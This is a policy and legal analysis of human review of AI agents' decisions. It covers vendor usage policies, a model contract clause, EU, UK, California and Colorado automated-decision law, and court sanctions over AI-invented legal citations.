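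A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must also stop, or hold a safe state, if it loses its connection to Anthropic's service. The equipment itself, or a controller that doesn't depend on the model, must enforce limits on things like speed, force or dose. For example, if an agent tells a warehouse robot to move at 20 miles an hour in an aisle with a limit of three, such a controller keeps the robot to three even if the supervisor is looking away.

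This is the best-drafted rule in the policies because it doesn't make safety depend entirely on someone noticing the mistake in time. It applies to business use as well as consumer products. Household devices are exempt if the worst they can do within the manufacturer's limits is cause discomfort or inconvenience. The duty to disclose the use of AI does not extend to physical actions.

OpenAI adds critical infrastructure and the safety components of products to the areas where high-stakes actions need human review. It doesn't specify whether an engineer at a power station, for example, must approve each change to a valve or may watch a screen while the agent works. Google's examples of high-risk domains don't include machinery, though the list is not exhaustive.

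### What counts as review?

OpenAI's policy does not define "human review". An employee who clicks "approve" on 40 loan refusals without opening a file has arguably reviewed them, since a human approved each one before it took effect. Google's term "supervision" is looser, as a supervisor might watch a dashboard and never look at an individual decision. OpenAI's phrase "appropriate involvement" for licensed professionals is similarly vague. A start-up could have a lawyer approve its standard questions once and then send out thousands of answers that no lawyer has read.

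Anthropic avoids some of these problems by specifying when the review happens and what power the reviewer has. But its policy doesn't define "meaningfully" either, and it doesn't specify how long a review should take or whether the reviewer must see the evidence behind a recommendation. A doctor who sees only "increase the dose to 20 mg" is less able to judge that recommendation than one who also sees the blood test.

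A ban on decisions based "solely" on AI, or one with similar wording, is easy to evade by adding any other input, however small. If an agent scores an applicant 31 out of 100 and a manager glances at the résumé before rejecting the applicant, the employer can say that it based the decision on both the score and the résumé. Lawmakers who used "solely" have had to deal with the same evasion.

"High-stakes" is also vague. OpenAI now explains that it means steps that "materially affect" important interests. This improves on the 2025 text, but a customer still has to guess what is material, such as whether a $500 purchase is material to a student. A fixed dollar threshold would be crude, but the customer could program it into the agent.

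### Reviewing hundreds of actions an hour

These clauses make the most sense for a system that writes one letter or recommends one treatment. An agent might take 300 actions in an hour, from opening files to sending messages. A reviewer who had to approve them all would have 12 seconds for each. If only 5% needed approval, the reviewer would have four minutes for each of those 15 actions. Whether a duty to review is workable therefore depends mostly on how well the contract identifies the actions that need approval.

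The existing clauses don't work well for long chains of small steps. An agent could place 50 separate $1,000 orders for chairs, none of which looks high-stakes on its own. It could also make the important choice before a human gets involved. If an agent reads 500 job applications and gives a manager the best ten, 490 people are rejected without a human looking at their applications, even if the manager interviews the other ten carefully. Anthropic's policy covers this case because it lists rejecting candidates as well as hiring them, but a rule that covered only the final decision would miss it.

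Anthropic makes users responsible for ensuring that the agents they build or deploy comply with the policy. Cornelißen concludes that a customer therefore can't excuse a breach by blaming the agent.

Meanwhile, vendors advertise agents that need little attention. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (September 29, 2026) describes Dots as "always-on agents that take on ongoing responsibility" and so give their users more time. Less than two months later, OpenAI expanded its rule on human review from decisions to actions. The description and the rule don't strictly conflict, because a user can let a Dot sort email and still approve its payments. OpenAI also promises a separate check before Dots act and lets users set their own rules, but an automated check is not human review. A customer who relied on the product to stop when necessary could breach the policy without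 realizing it.

Vendors shouldn't sell an agent for payments or hiring without a reliable way to make it wait for human approval, even though they may have good reason to leave spending limits to the customer.

### What happens if a customer skips the review?

A customer that violates a vendor's terms may lose access to its service. Rijo noticed that Anthropic changed its condition for acting in 2026. It used to act if it learned of a violation, but now it may warn, limit, suspend or terminate a customer if it only suspects one. OpenAI can also withdraw access or impose other penalties, and it allows appeals. Google's written policy is milder. According to its enforcement page, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google notifies users after it confirms a violation, and repeated violations may lead to restrictions, which users can appeal. For a company whose hiring or customer service runs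 on one vendor's agent, a suspension could cost far more than the vendor's fees.

The breach can also cost the customer money in a lawsuit. If an employer let an agent built on Claude reject 490 applicants without review and one of them sued Anthropic, the employer might have to pay for Anthropic's defense under the contract's indemnity for prohibited uses. Uphold also requires business users to cover third-party claims caused by a breach of its terms. A customer could also lose a vendor's copyright indemnity if that indemnity depends on compliance with the usage policy, even though the missing review had nothing to do with copyright.

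The review rule also gives the vendor a defense. If the furnishing firm tried to recover its $18,000 loss from OpenAI, OpenAI could argue that the order was a high-stakes transaction and that an employee reviewing it would have noticed the extra zero. The firm would have to argue that the rule didn't cover the order, or that review would have made no difference. Kevin Williams, the consultant who expects a major verdict to change the standard terms, told Barry that the organizations that survive that verdict will be those with audit trails proving that a person reviewed the output before anyone acted on it.

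The rejected applicants are not parties to the contract, so they normally can't sue the employer for breaking it. They might use the policy as evidence of what a careful employer would have done, which could help a claim in negligence or discrimination but would not be enough to win it.

No vendor is publicly known to have cut off a customer for skipping human review. Google's examples of the misuse it looks for include fraud and attempts to bypass safety protections, but not unsupervised decisions. Anthropic's announcement of its 2026 policy likewise refers to misuse in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance. One likely reason is that a vendor can see a prompt asking its model to rank applicants but usually can't see whether a manager read the files afterwards. Until vendors can see this, these clauses will do more to protect them after something goes wrong than to make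 customers review decisions.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 the US Department of Defense challenged Anthropic's limits on how customers may use its AI. Anthropic's usage policy prohibited mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the company refused to remove those restrictions. On February 27 the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security under a federal procurement statute, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026). ConductAtlas lists federal agencies and defense contractors among those affected.

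An ordinary customer that dislikes a usage policy has to negotiate or find another vendor. The Pentagon could also threaten Anthropic's business with other customers, so Anthropic risked losing much more than one contract by keeping the limit.

The case for the Pentagon is that an elected government answers to voters and courts for its use of force, whereas a private supplier doesn't. If each supplier could add its own limits, the military might find out during a conflict that a system won't do something legal. The case for Anthropic is that a manufacturer knows its product's weaknesses and shouldn't have to sell it for a purpose it considers unsafe. A buyer that disagrees can choose a different product. The second argument seems stronger for limits agreed on before the work began, but the worry about a supplier changing its policy halfway through a contract remains.

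ConductAtlas' record dates from the day of the designation, so it doesn't show whether the designation still applies. Anthropic, however, kept its restrictions. Its November 2026 policy prohibits using Claude to develop any weapon, not only fully autonomous ones, or to operate software for targeting or fire control. It also prohibits tracking people without their consent. However, Anthropic may agree on different restrictions with certain government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. An agency's permitted uses therefore depend on its own contract as well as the published policy.

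OpenAI's policy also bans weapons development and use, but the company can approve national security uses case by case. Approved customers must preserve human judgment over high-stakes decisions, including the use of force, and may not use OpenAI's tools for mass domestic surveillance.

Both approaches have the same drafting problem as the civilian clauses. If a weapon selects a target and waits two seconds for an operator to press a button, it is not "fully autonomous", and a human has exercised some sort of judgment. To keep people in charge of such decisions, a limit would have to specify what the operator must know and how much time they must have.

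### A clause that would work better

The following clause is for a contract between a vendor and a business customer. Schedule 1 is a page at the back where the parties fill in the numbers.

> The agent may take a Listed Action only after a Reviewer approves it. Listed Actions are (a) payments, orders and deletions above the limits in Schedule 1, counting related actions together, and (b) advice to, or decisions about, an individual concerning health, legal rights, money, work or housing. A Reviewer must be competent to judge the action, see the original instruction and the supporting evidence, and be free to refuse approval. The customer must give Reviewers the time per action set in Schedule 1 and tell affected individuals that AI was involved. The vendor must supply a control that holds every Listed Action until it is approved and records who approved it. If machinery cannot wait for approval,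 it must instead operate within limits independent of the model and under the supervision of a person with a stop control. A party that breaches this clause bears the loss its breach causes, up to the amount in Schedule 1, regardless of the general liability cap.

- **"Only after a Reviewer has approved that action"** replaces "review" and "solely". It rules out an audit at the end of the month, and it doesn't matter how many other inputs went into the decision.
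- **"Above the limits in Schedule 1"** replaces "high-stakes" with a number. If the furnishing firm chose $10,000, the intended order for $5,000 would go straight through and the one for $50,000 would wait.
- **"Counting related actions together"** stops the agent from avoiding the limit with 50 orders for $1,000 each. Schedule 1 should define "related", for example as orders from the same seller within a week.
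- **"Advice to an individual, or a decision about one"** covers internal tools as well as consumer products. Each of the 490 rejections would need approval, which may persuade some employers to have people read the applications in the first place.
- **"Competent to judge the action"** means a doctor for a dose and an office manager for chairs. It leaves any licensing requirement to the law.
- **"See the original instruction and the supporting evidence"** would put "100 chairs" next to "1,000 chairs" on the approval screen. A reviewer who saw only the order might assume that the firm was expanding.
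- **"Free to refuse"** protects an employee whose boss complains about every delay.
- **"The time per action set in Schedule 1"** prevents the customer from giving one person 300 approvals an hour. If the parties set four minutes, a reviewer can handle at most 15.
- **"Tell affected individuals that AI was involved"** lets a rejected applicant ask how the employer used it. Like Anthropic's policy, the clause doesn't require the customer to name the vendor.
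- **"A control that holds every Listed Action until approval"** gives the vendor a duty too. A vendor that requires review would have to sell a product that can wait for one, and an agent that skipped the pause would put its vendor in breach.
- **"Records who approved it"** gives both sides evidence of whether the review took place.
- **"Limits independent of the model"** borrows from Anthropic's rule on physical actions, for cases where a person could not react quickly enough.
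- **"The loss its breach causes"** prevents a vendor from escaping a claim because of some unrelated review that the customer missed. It also overrides the usual cap of a year's fees. If the vendor's control failed and the chairs went out unapproved, the firm could recover its full $18,000, provided Schedule 1 set the amount at least that high. If an employee looked at the order properly and approved it anyway, neither side would be in breach and the firm would bear the loss.

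## When does the law require a human decision, and what counts as one?

No general law in the European Union, Britain, California or Colorado requires a person to approve everything an AI agent does. The laws in these places cover decisions about individuals, such as who gets a loan or a job. Even for those decisions, a company can often let software decide if a rejected person can ask a human to review the decision. None of these laws covers an order for 1,000 chairs from a furniture company.

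Unlike a vendor's usage policy, these laws may let a rejected applicant demand an explanation or a fresh decision.

### The European rule on automated decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, governs what organizations do with information about identifiable people. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's introduction gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention. Although the article describes a right, the EU Court of Justice treats it as a prohibition, so a company must comply even if nobody objects.

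The duty falls on the "controller", the organization that decides why and how to use the data. If a bank uses a vendor's AI agent to screen loan applications, the bank is normally the controller.

A company may still automate such a decision in three situations:

- **The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.** European regulators interpret "necessary" narrowly and ask whether a less intrusive method would work.
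- **EU or national law authorizes it.** That law must include suitable safeguards. Monitoring for tax fraud is a typical example.
- **The person has explicitly consented.** The consent must be free, which is doubtful if the company offers no other way to apply.

When an automated decision relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. When a law authorizes the automation, that law's safeguards may include human intervention, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.

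So a bank can automate its refusals under one of the exceptions and employ a few people to hear complaints. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed making this easier by letting companies rely on the contract exception even when a human could have made the decision.

### When a score is already the decision

The rule would be easy to avoid if one company could calculate a score and another could formally act on it. The Court of Justice closed much of this loophole on December 7, 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. After receiving information from SCHUFA, a lender had refused a loan to a person the judgment calls OQ. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held. SCHUFA supplied the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights, which it considered a trade secret. It also argued that only the lenders made decisions.

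The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. The judges also noted that OQ would otherwise have had trouble getting an explanation, since the lender didn't know how SCHUFA calculated its scores.

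"Draws strongly" has no precise threshold. A lender that refuses 98 of every 100 low-scoring applicants surely draws strongly on the score, and one that treats it as a minor factor among ten probably does not. Cases in between are uncertain.

By the same reasoning, an AI agent that ranks 500 job applicants might be making the decision even if a manager signs the rejection letters. A vendor that only processes an employer's data on the employer's instructions normally isn't a controller, so the duties to the applicants would stay with the employer. SCHUFA was a controller because it calculated scores for its own business. In *Mobley v. Workday*, by contrast, a vendor may be directly liable because employers delegated decisions to it.

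People can also demand an explanation they can use. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the data, and that a copy of the algorithm would not have been enough.

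### How Britain loosened the rule

Britain kept article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. Since February 5, 2026, a company no longer needs one of the three exceptions to automate most significant decisions. It still needs an ordinary legal basis for using the data, and it must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

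An employer can therefore let an AI agent reject job applicants by itself, as long as applicants can have a person review the decision afterwards. The old limits now apply mainly to sensitive data. If the agent used applicants' health records, the employer would need the applicants' explicit consent or a legal basis involving a substantial public interest.

Under the new law, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The government can make regulations on what does or doesn't count as meaningful, provided Parliament approves them. It could use that power to tighten the test, but a future government could also use it to declare that a quick look is enough.

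Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on March 31 and took comments until May 29. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026), the regulator describes the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions" to "a right of challenge with safeguards". A person who doesn't challenge a decision may therefore never have a human consider their case.

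### What the AI Act requires, and when

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates "high-risk" AI systems whether or not a human makes the final decision. Its list of high-risk uses includes screening job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness, deciding on public benefits and setting prices for life and health insurance. A system on the list may be exempt if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but not if it profiles people.

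Article 14 requires the vendor to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. Article 26 requires the business customer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

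Neither article generally requires someone to approve each decision before it takes effect. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although police and border authorities are sometimes exempt.

The customer must also tell people that it is using a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Under article 86, someone who suffers a significant adverse effect can ask the customer to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The act gives them no right to a new decision by a human, so they would have to rely on the GDPR for that.

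The oversight duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them nine days before that date, mainly because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready. Articles 14 and 26 will now apply from:

- December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring and credit;
- August 2, 2028 for AI that is part of certain regulated products, or is itself such a product.

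Some systems have even longer to comply. A hiring agent first sold in November 2027 can stay on the market under the old rules until its design changes significantly. If a public authority uses the agent, the vendor and the authority must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the design hasn't changed. Vendors often replace the model underlying an AI agent, so they may soon have to argue about which updates are significant.

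The same regulation weakened a general duty to train staff. Vendors and customers must now "take measures to support" their employees' understanding of AI, but needn't guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Article 26 will still require reviewers of high-risk systems to be competent.

### California lets a real reviewer end the duties

California's rules are part of its consumer privacy law, which covers larger businesses and those that trade heavily in personal data. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology* says the regulations took effect on January 1, 2026. The duties on automated decisions start on January 1, 2027, according to DLA Piper's *CCPA 2025 updated regulations* (2025).

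California's automated decisionmaking rules cover decisions to provide or deny financial services, housing, education, work or healthcare. For employees and applicants, Littler's *California's Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* lists hiring, allocation of work, pay, promotion, demotion, suspension and termination. The business that uses the technology must notify people beforehand, explain on request how it used the technology in their case, and let them opt out.

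A business can refuse the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. In hiring, it can also refuse if the software assesses only the applicant's ability to do the job, works as intended and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. An applicant may therefore have no right to a human decision at all.

California's rules on automated decision-making apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business avoids the rules if a human reviewer understands the output, analyzes it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the result. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* compares this exemption to the focus on fully automated decisions in the EU and Britain. If a manager reviews an AI agent's ranking of applicants in this way, the applicants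 lose their rights under these rules, even if the manager usually agrees with the agent.

### In Colorado, influence is enough

On May 14, 2026, Colorado repealed its 2024 AI act before its main duties had taken effect. The replacement applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI might delay it.

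The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers much the same areas as California's rules, plus insurance and essential public services. But it applies whenever software "materially influences" a decision, for example by scoring or ranking people, so a business can't avoid the law by adding a human to the process. For the law to apply, the score or ranking must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome.

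The business that uses the software must tell people about it in advance. If the decision goes against someone, the business has 30 days to describe the software's role in plain language. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for "meaningful human review and reconsideration", but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A company that rejects 100,000 job applicants might argue that reviewing every rejection is unreasonable, but a landlord who turns down 20 tenants a year could hardly do so. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, usually after giving the business 60 days to fix the problem.

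Hospitals and other organizations covered by the federal health privacy law are mostly exempt, except as employers. Insurers subject to Colorado's insurance rules on algorithms count as compliant for their insurance business.

Two of the law's provisions affect contracts between vendors and customers. The first voids any clause that makes either party pay for the other's own unlawful discrimination in these decisions. So if a hiring agent discriminated because of the vendor's fault, the vendor couldn't use an indemnity to pass its damages on to the employer. The second exempts a general chatbot if nobody markets it or sets it up for such decisions and its usage policy prohibits using its output for them. Anthropic's and OpenAI's current policies may not qualify, because they allow many such decisions after human review.

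### Do refunds, emails and purchases count?

Most of an agent's routine actions aren't decisions about an individual's life, so these laws don't cover them. The table below assumes that no human reviews the action and that the business is large enough for California's rules to apply.

| Agent's action | GDPR and UK law | AI Act oversight duties, once they apply | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
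| Emails a customer a delivery date | No | No | No | No |
| Orders 1,000 chairs from a company | No | No | No | No |
| Refuses a $40 refund for a sweater | Probably not | No | No | No |
| Picks 10 of 500 job applicants for interview | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refuses a consumer loan | Yes | Yes | Yes, but often exempt | Yes |

Whether the GDPR covers the refused refund is debatable, because it applies to decisions with legal effects as well as significant ones. If the shopper had a legal right to return the sweater, the refusal arguably affects that right, even though only $40 is at stake. Colorado's law more clearly doesn't apply, because a sweater refund isn't in any of the areas it covers. The law also excludes customer-service triage, routine scheduling and measures against fraud.

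The type of action an agent takes is a poor guide to whether it has made a decision. An agent that emails a rejection letter is only delivering a message if a manager has already decided whom to reject, but it has made the decision if it chose the recipients itself.

Laws on automated decisions can apply to a purchase if the seller is an individual. If a large company's AI purchasing agent chooses between self-employed upholsterers, California's rules could apply because they include opportunities for independent contractors, but Colorado's employment category covers only work that may create an employer-employee relationship.

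Britain's regulator may apply its rules to more of everyday commerce. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* reports that the draft guidance gives dynamic pricing and discriminatory offers as examples of decisions that may affect people's choices. An agent that offers each shopper a different price could therefore need the British safeguards. A decision's effect also depends on context, and Inside Privacy notes the draft's example of a frozen bank account. A two-hour freeze may be trivial for someone with a second account but serious for someone whose rent is due that day.

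### What makes a review real?

LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's local authorities, explains that human review has two roles in these laws. Review before a decision can determine whether the decision counts as solely automated. Review may also be a duty in itself, for instance when someone challenges a result. A token review isn't enough in either role.

The laws and guidance agree on much of what a reviewer needs.

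| Source of the test | Understanding the output | Other information | Time | Power over the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, under EU guidelines | Capability to change the decision | All relevant data | No minimum | Authority to change it |
| UK draft guidance | Training | Relevant data | Timing counts, no set minimum | Power to alter it |
| AI Act | Competence and training, awareness of automation bias | Not specified | No minimum | Authority to override or stop the system |
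| California | Knows how to interpret and use the output | Any other relevant information | No minimum | Authority to make or change the decision |
| Colorado | Training, plus the output's limits and main factors | Relevant, available primary evidence | No minimum | Authority to approve, modify or override |

The first row draws on guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, which the ICO quotes. The British criteria come from Leiu (2026), in *Automated decision-making*, and the Californian criteria come from the text quoted by Faegre Drinker (2025).

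**Competence** includes knowing the system's limitations. A loan officer may know that 640 is a low score without knowing that the tool performs badly for people who have recently moved to the country. Colorado requires the vendor to tell the customer about the system's known limitations, and the reviewer must have enough information to understand the important ones.

**Other information** lets the reviewer discover a mistake. If an agent reads a salary of $60,000 as $6,000, the officer will find the recommendation sensible unless they can also see the application. Colorado's rule is the best of these because it requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence as well as the agent's summary.

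A reviewer's authority to override the system has to exist in practice. In 2019 the British data protection regulator advised that reviewers should be confident they won't be penalized for using it (Data Protection Report, *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making*, 2019).

None of the tests sets a minimum time for each case. A fixed number of minutes would be crude, since a mortgage takes longer to check than a $300 credit limit. But a reviewer can't consider primary evidence in ten seconds, so the other requirements imply some minimum. The AI Act's "necessary support" could also include enough time. The British guidance on timing covers whether the reviewer can still influence the outcome, not whether they have long enough to think.

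Colorado adds that the reviewer must not "default to the system output". A sensible reading is that the reviewer has to form a view from the evidence and may then reach the same result as the software, even in every case.

A much weaker test applies to Britain's intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence the result. Under that wording, a decision would not count as entirely automated if a reviewer had that opportunity but never looked at the file.

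### A loan officer who never disagrees

A trained loan officer with the authority to change any result might receive 200 AI recommendations a day, some to lend and some to refuse, and follow every one. In an eight-hour day without breaks, the officer would have an average of 2 minutes and 24 seconds per application.

A day in which the officer changes no recommendations proves little. If the tool made mistakes at random in one of every 1,000 recommendations, and the officer reviewed 200 a day, about four days in five would contain no mistakes. Over a month of 20 working days, the officer would approve 4,000 recommendations, and the chance that all of them were right would be only about 2%. A month without changes therefore means that either the tool is extraordinarily accurate or the officer is missing its mistakes.

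**Under the GDPR**, the decisions are probably solely automated unless the lender can show that the officer really assesses them. The British regulator advised in 2019, when the GDPR still applied in the UK, that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system's outputs and "cannot demonstrate they have genuinely assessed them". As evidence, the lender would need notes, records of which documents the officer opened, or test cases with deliberate errors that the officer caught.

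In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's decisions to cut off drivers whom its software suspected of fraud. Uber argued that employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found their review little more than symbolic, partly because Uber hadn't shown how qualified the employees were.

If the loan decisions are solely automated, the lender needs an exception, and rejected applicants can demand that a person properly reconsider their cases. If the recommendations came from a credit agency like SCHUFA, the agency could also have duties, because the officer clearly draws strongly on its scores.

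**In Britain**, the finding would probably be the same, but the lender could carry on if it used no sensitive data and offered the four safeguards.

**Under the AI Act**, credit assessment is high-risk whether or not the officer's involvement is meaningful enough to count as a human decision. From December 2027, the lender will have to give the officer enough support. If the officer had little more than two minutes per file and made no overrides in a month, that would be good evidence that the lender had not done so.

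**In California**, the officer has the required authority but fails the test if they don't analyze the output and other information. The rules on automated decisions would then apply, though many bank loans would fall outside them because the state's privacy law exempts data that the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law, already covers.

**In Colorado**, the law applies no matter how carefully the officer works, because the recommendations materially influence the loan decisions. Rejected applicants can request a meaningful review, which the officer can't provide by clicking "approve" again.

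### Do these rules protect dignity or reward token review?

The case for requiring a human decision starts with how institutions should treat people. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* connects the European rule to human dignity and describes its aim as protecting people from becoming "the mere object of a machine decision". On this view, a lender owes a rejected borrower a hearing even if its software is more accurate on average than the loan officer.

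The right to contest a decision also has practical value. Suppose a borrower missed two payments while in the hospital. The credit data shows the missed payments but not the reason. If the borrower contests the decision, a person can read a letter from the hospital and take it into account. A challenge may also expose a fault that affects thousands of other people, since software tends to repeat its mistakes.

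But human review does nothing for a borrower's dignity if the official doesn't read the file. The GDPR and California's rules can even give companies a reason to employ such officials. A lender that openly automates its decisions must give notice, explain them and handle challenges, but it may avoid most of these duties by using human reviewers. If the loan officer costs $60,000 a year and approves 50,000 recommendations in that time, this nominal review costs the lender $1.20 per decision.

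Token human review doesn't meet the legal requirement, because the reviewer's involvement must be meaningful. But token review is hard to detect. A rejected applicant gets the same letter whether the reviewer spent 20 minutes on the file or two seconds, and regulators can inspect only a few companies. Insurers' rapid denials of medical claims have raised suspicions of token review.

Evidence from Britain suggests that the problem is common, though confusion may be as much to blame as evasion. The regulator spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many who used automated recruitment were "likely relying on solely automated decisions". Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that employers often didn't realize they were doing so. ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also cites evidence that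 organizations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Thirty employers are too few to estimate how widespread the practice is.

Colorado's approach is better on this point because it bases rights on how much the software influenced the result, so a company gains nothing by adding a person who always agrees. The *SCHUFA* judgment moves European law in the same direction. Colorado's remedy is weak, however, because a company can refuse a review that isn't "commercially reasonable" and the applicant can't sue under the act. A stronger law would combine Colorado's broad coverage with Britain's right to human intervention, which doesn't depend on whether a review is commercially reasonable.

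That would also be a better use of the loan officer's day. If 15 rejected applicants asked for a review, the officer could spend 32 minutes on each, instead of less than two and a half minutes on each of 200. But only people who complain would benefit. Applicants who assume the computer must be right would get no review, and neither would borrowers whom the software had wrongly approved for loans they can't afford.

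## What must lawyers, doctors, insurers and financial firms still decide themselves?

Few professional rules forbid AI agents. Most hold a licensed person or a firm responsible for the work, but this doesn't ensure human judgment, because people can be held responsible for decisions they didn't make. The strictest rules are recent American state laws on therapy and health insurance, which require a licensed human to make certain decisions.

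Professional rules can require three different things. If a rule requires a human decision, a person must make the judgment. If it requires a human signature, a person must sign the result, whoever or whatever produced it. If it requires only human accountability, a person or company must answer for the result, however it came about.

| Task | What the rules demand | Who faces punishment |
|---|---|---|
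| Filing a document in a US federal court | Signature, after a reasonable check | The lawyer, and sometimes in effect the client |
| Providing therapy in Illinois | Human decision | Whoever provides the unlawful therapy |
| Renewing a prescription in Utah's pilots, after the first phase | A doctor's name on the prescription | The company, and possibly the doctor |
| Denying treatment as medically unnecessary in California | Human decision | The insurer |
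| Trading for a client in the US | Mostly accountability | The firm, and sometimes a supervisor |

These duties apply on top of the general laws on automated decisions and vendors' own restrictions.

### Lawyers must check what they file

In July 2024 the American Bar Association (ABA) explained in Formal Opinion 512 how its existing model rules of conduct apply to generative AI. The opinion is advisory, but most states base their binding rules on the ABA's. Under the opinion, lawyers must understand a tool well enough to use it competently, and they must keep clients' information confidential and supervise how their staff use the tool. They may not rely on AI alone for work that calls for professional judgment.

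How much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. The ABA gives the example of a lawyer who uses AI to summarize a large set of long contracts. If the lawyer has already checked the tool's summaries against a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate, the lawyer doesn't necessarily have to read all the rest. An AI agent could therefore do some legal work that no lawyer reads in full.

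In federal civil cases, Rule 11 requires a lawyer to sign every filing, unless the party has no lawyer. By signing, the lawyer certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. An agent may write the whole brief, but the lawyer who signs it vouches for the cases it cites. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports a change to Florida's court rules that explicitly requires filings to include a verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited".

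Lawyers still need to check the answers they get from paid specialist research tools. A 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC's article, found that legal tools designed to look up real documents before answering still made things up at rates of 17% to 33%. Newer tools may do better, but their citations are still worth checking because a lawyer can look one up in less than a minute.

Many people still don't check AI output before submitting it to a court. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public list of court decisions in cases where AI invented material. By October 10, 2026, it had reached 2,184 cases, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal AI company Vaquill. Fewer than 2,184 lawyers are involved, because the list includes people who represent themselves and some cases where AI use was only alleged. The list also leaves out mistakes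 that courts didn't notice or write about.

The punishments vary widely. A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over one brief but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that Ohio's Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer in November 2026 for dishonesty about four invented cases and for other violations.

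Clients can suffer too. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York case that a federal judge ended because of a lawyer's false citations. The judge later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had discovered them. Ending a case also hurts the client, who may not have known that the lawyer used AI. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes a lawyer who was fined for using police testimony that ChatGPT had invented. The client, who was appealing a murder conviction, had far more to lose than the lawyer.

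### Who answers for a fake citation in England?

In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (June 2025), the English High Court considered together two cases in which several people could have caught a mistake. In such cases, each person may assume that someone else has checked. The court held that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, before they advise a client or go to court. The duty also applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, just as they are responsible for a trainee's work.

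In *Ayinde*, a homeless man's barrister cited five cases that did not exist. The law center that had hired the barrister did not normally check barristers' citations. In the other case, *Al-Haroun*, a solicitor's client who was claiming £89.4 million from a bank did the legal research himself, partly with AI. Of the 45 citations that reached the court, 18 were to nonexistent cases. One of the fake judgments was attributed to the judge hearing the application.

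| Person | Conduct | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Barrister in *Ayinde* | Cited the five fake cases | Referral to the barristers' regulator |
| Solicitor in *Ayinde* | Responded inadequately when the other side raised the problem | Referral to the solicitors' regulator |
| Paralegal in *Ayinde* | Followed the solicitor's instructions | Cleared of any fault |
| Solicitor in *Al-Haroun* | Relied on the client's research | Referral to the solicitors' regulator |
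| Client in *Al-Haroun* | Produced the false citations | No sanction, because the court was examining the lawyers' conduct |
| Barrister in *Al-Haroun* | Advised against the application but did not point out the fakes | No referral |

The barrister in *Ayinde* denied using AI to write the document. The judges reasoned that she had either included fake cases deliberately or used AI and lied about it. Either would be contempt of court, which can lead to two years in prison. They did not start contempt proceedings, partly because she was very junior and questions remained about her supervision, but they warned that their leniency was not a precedent.

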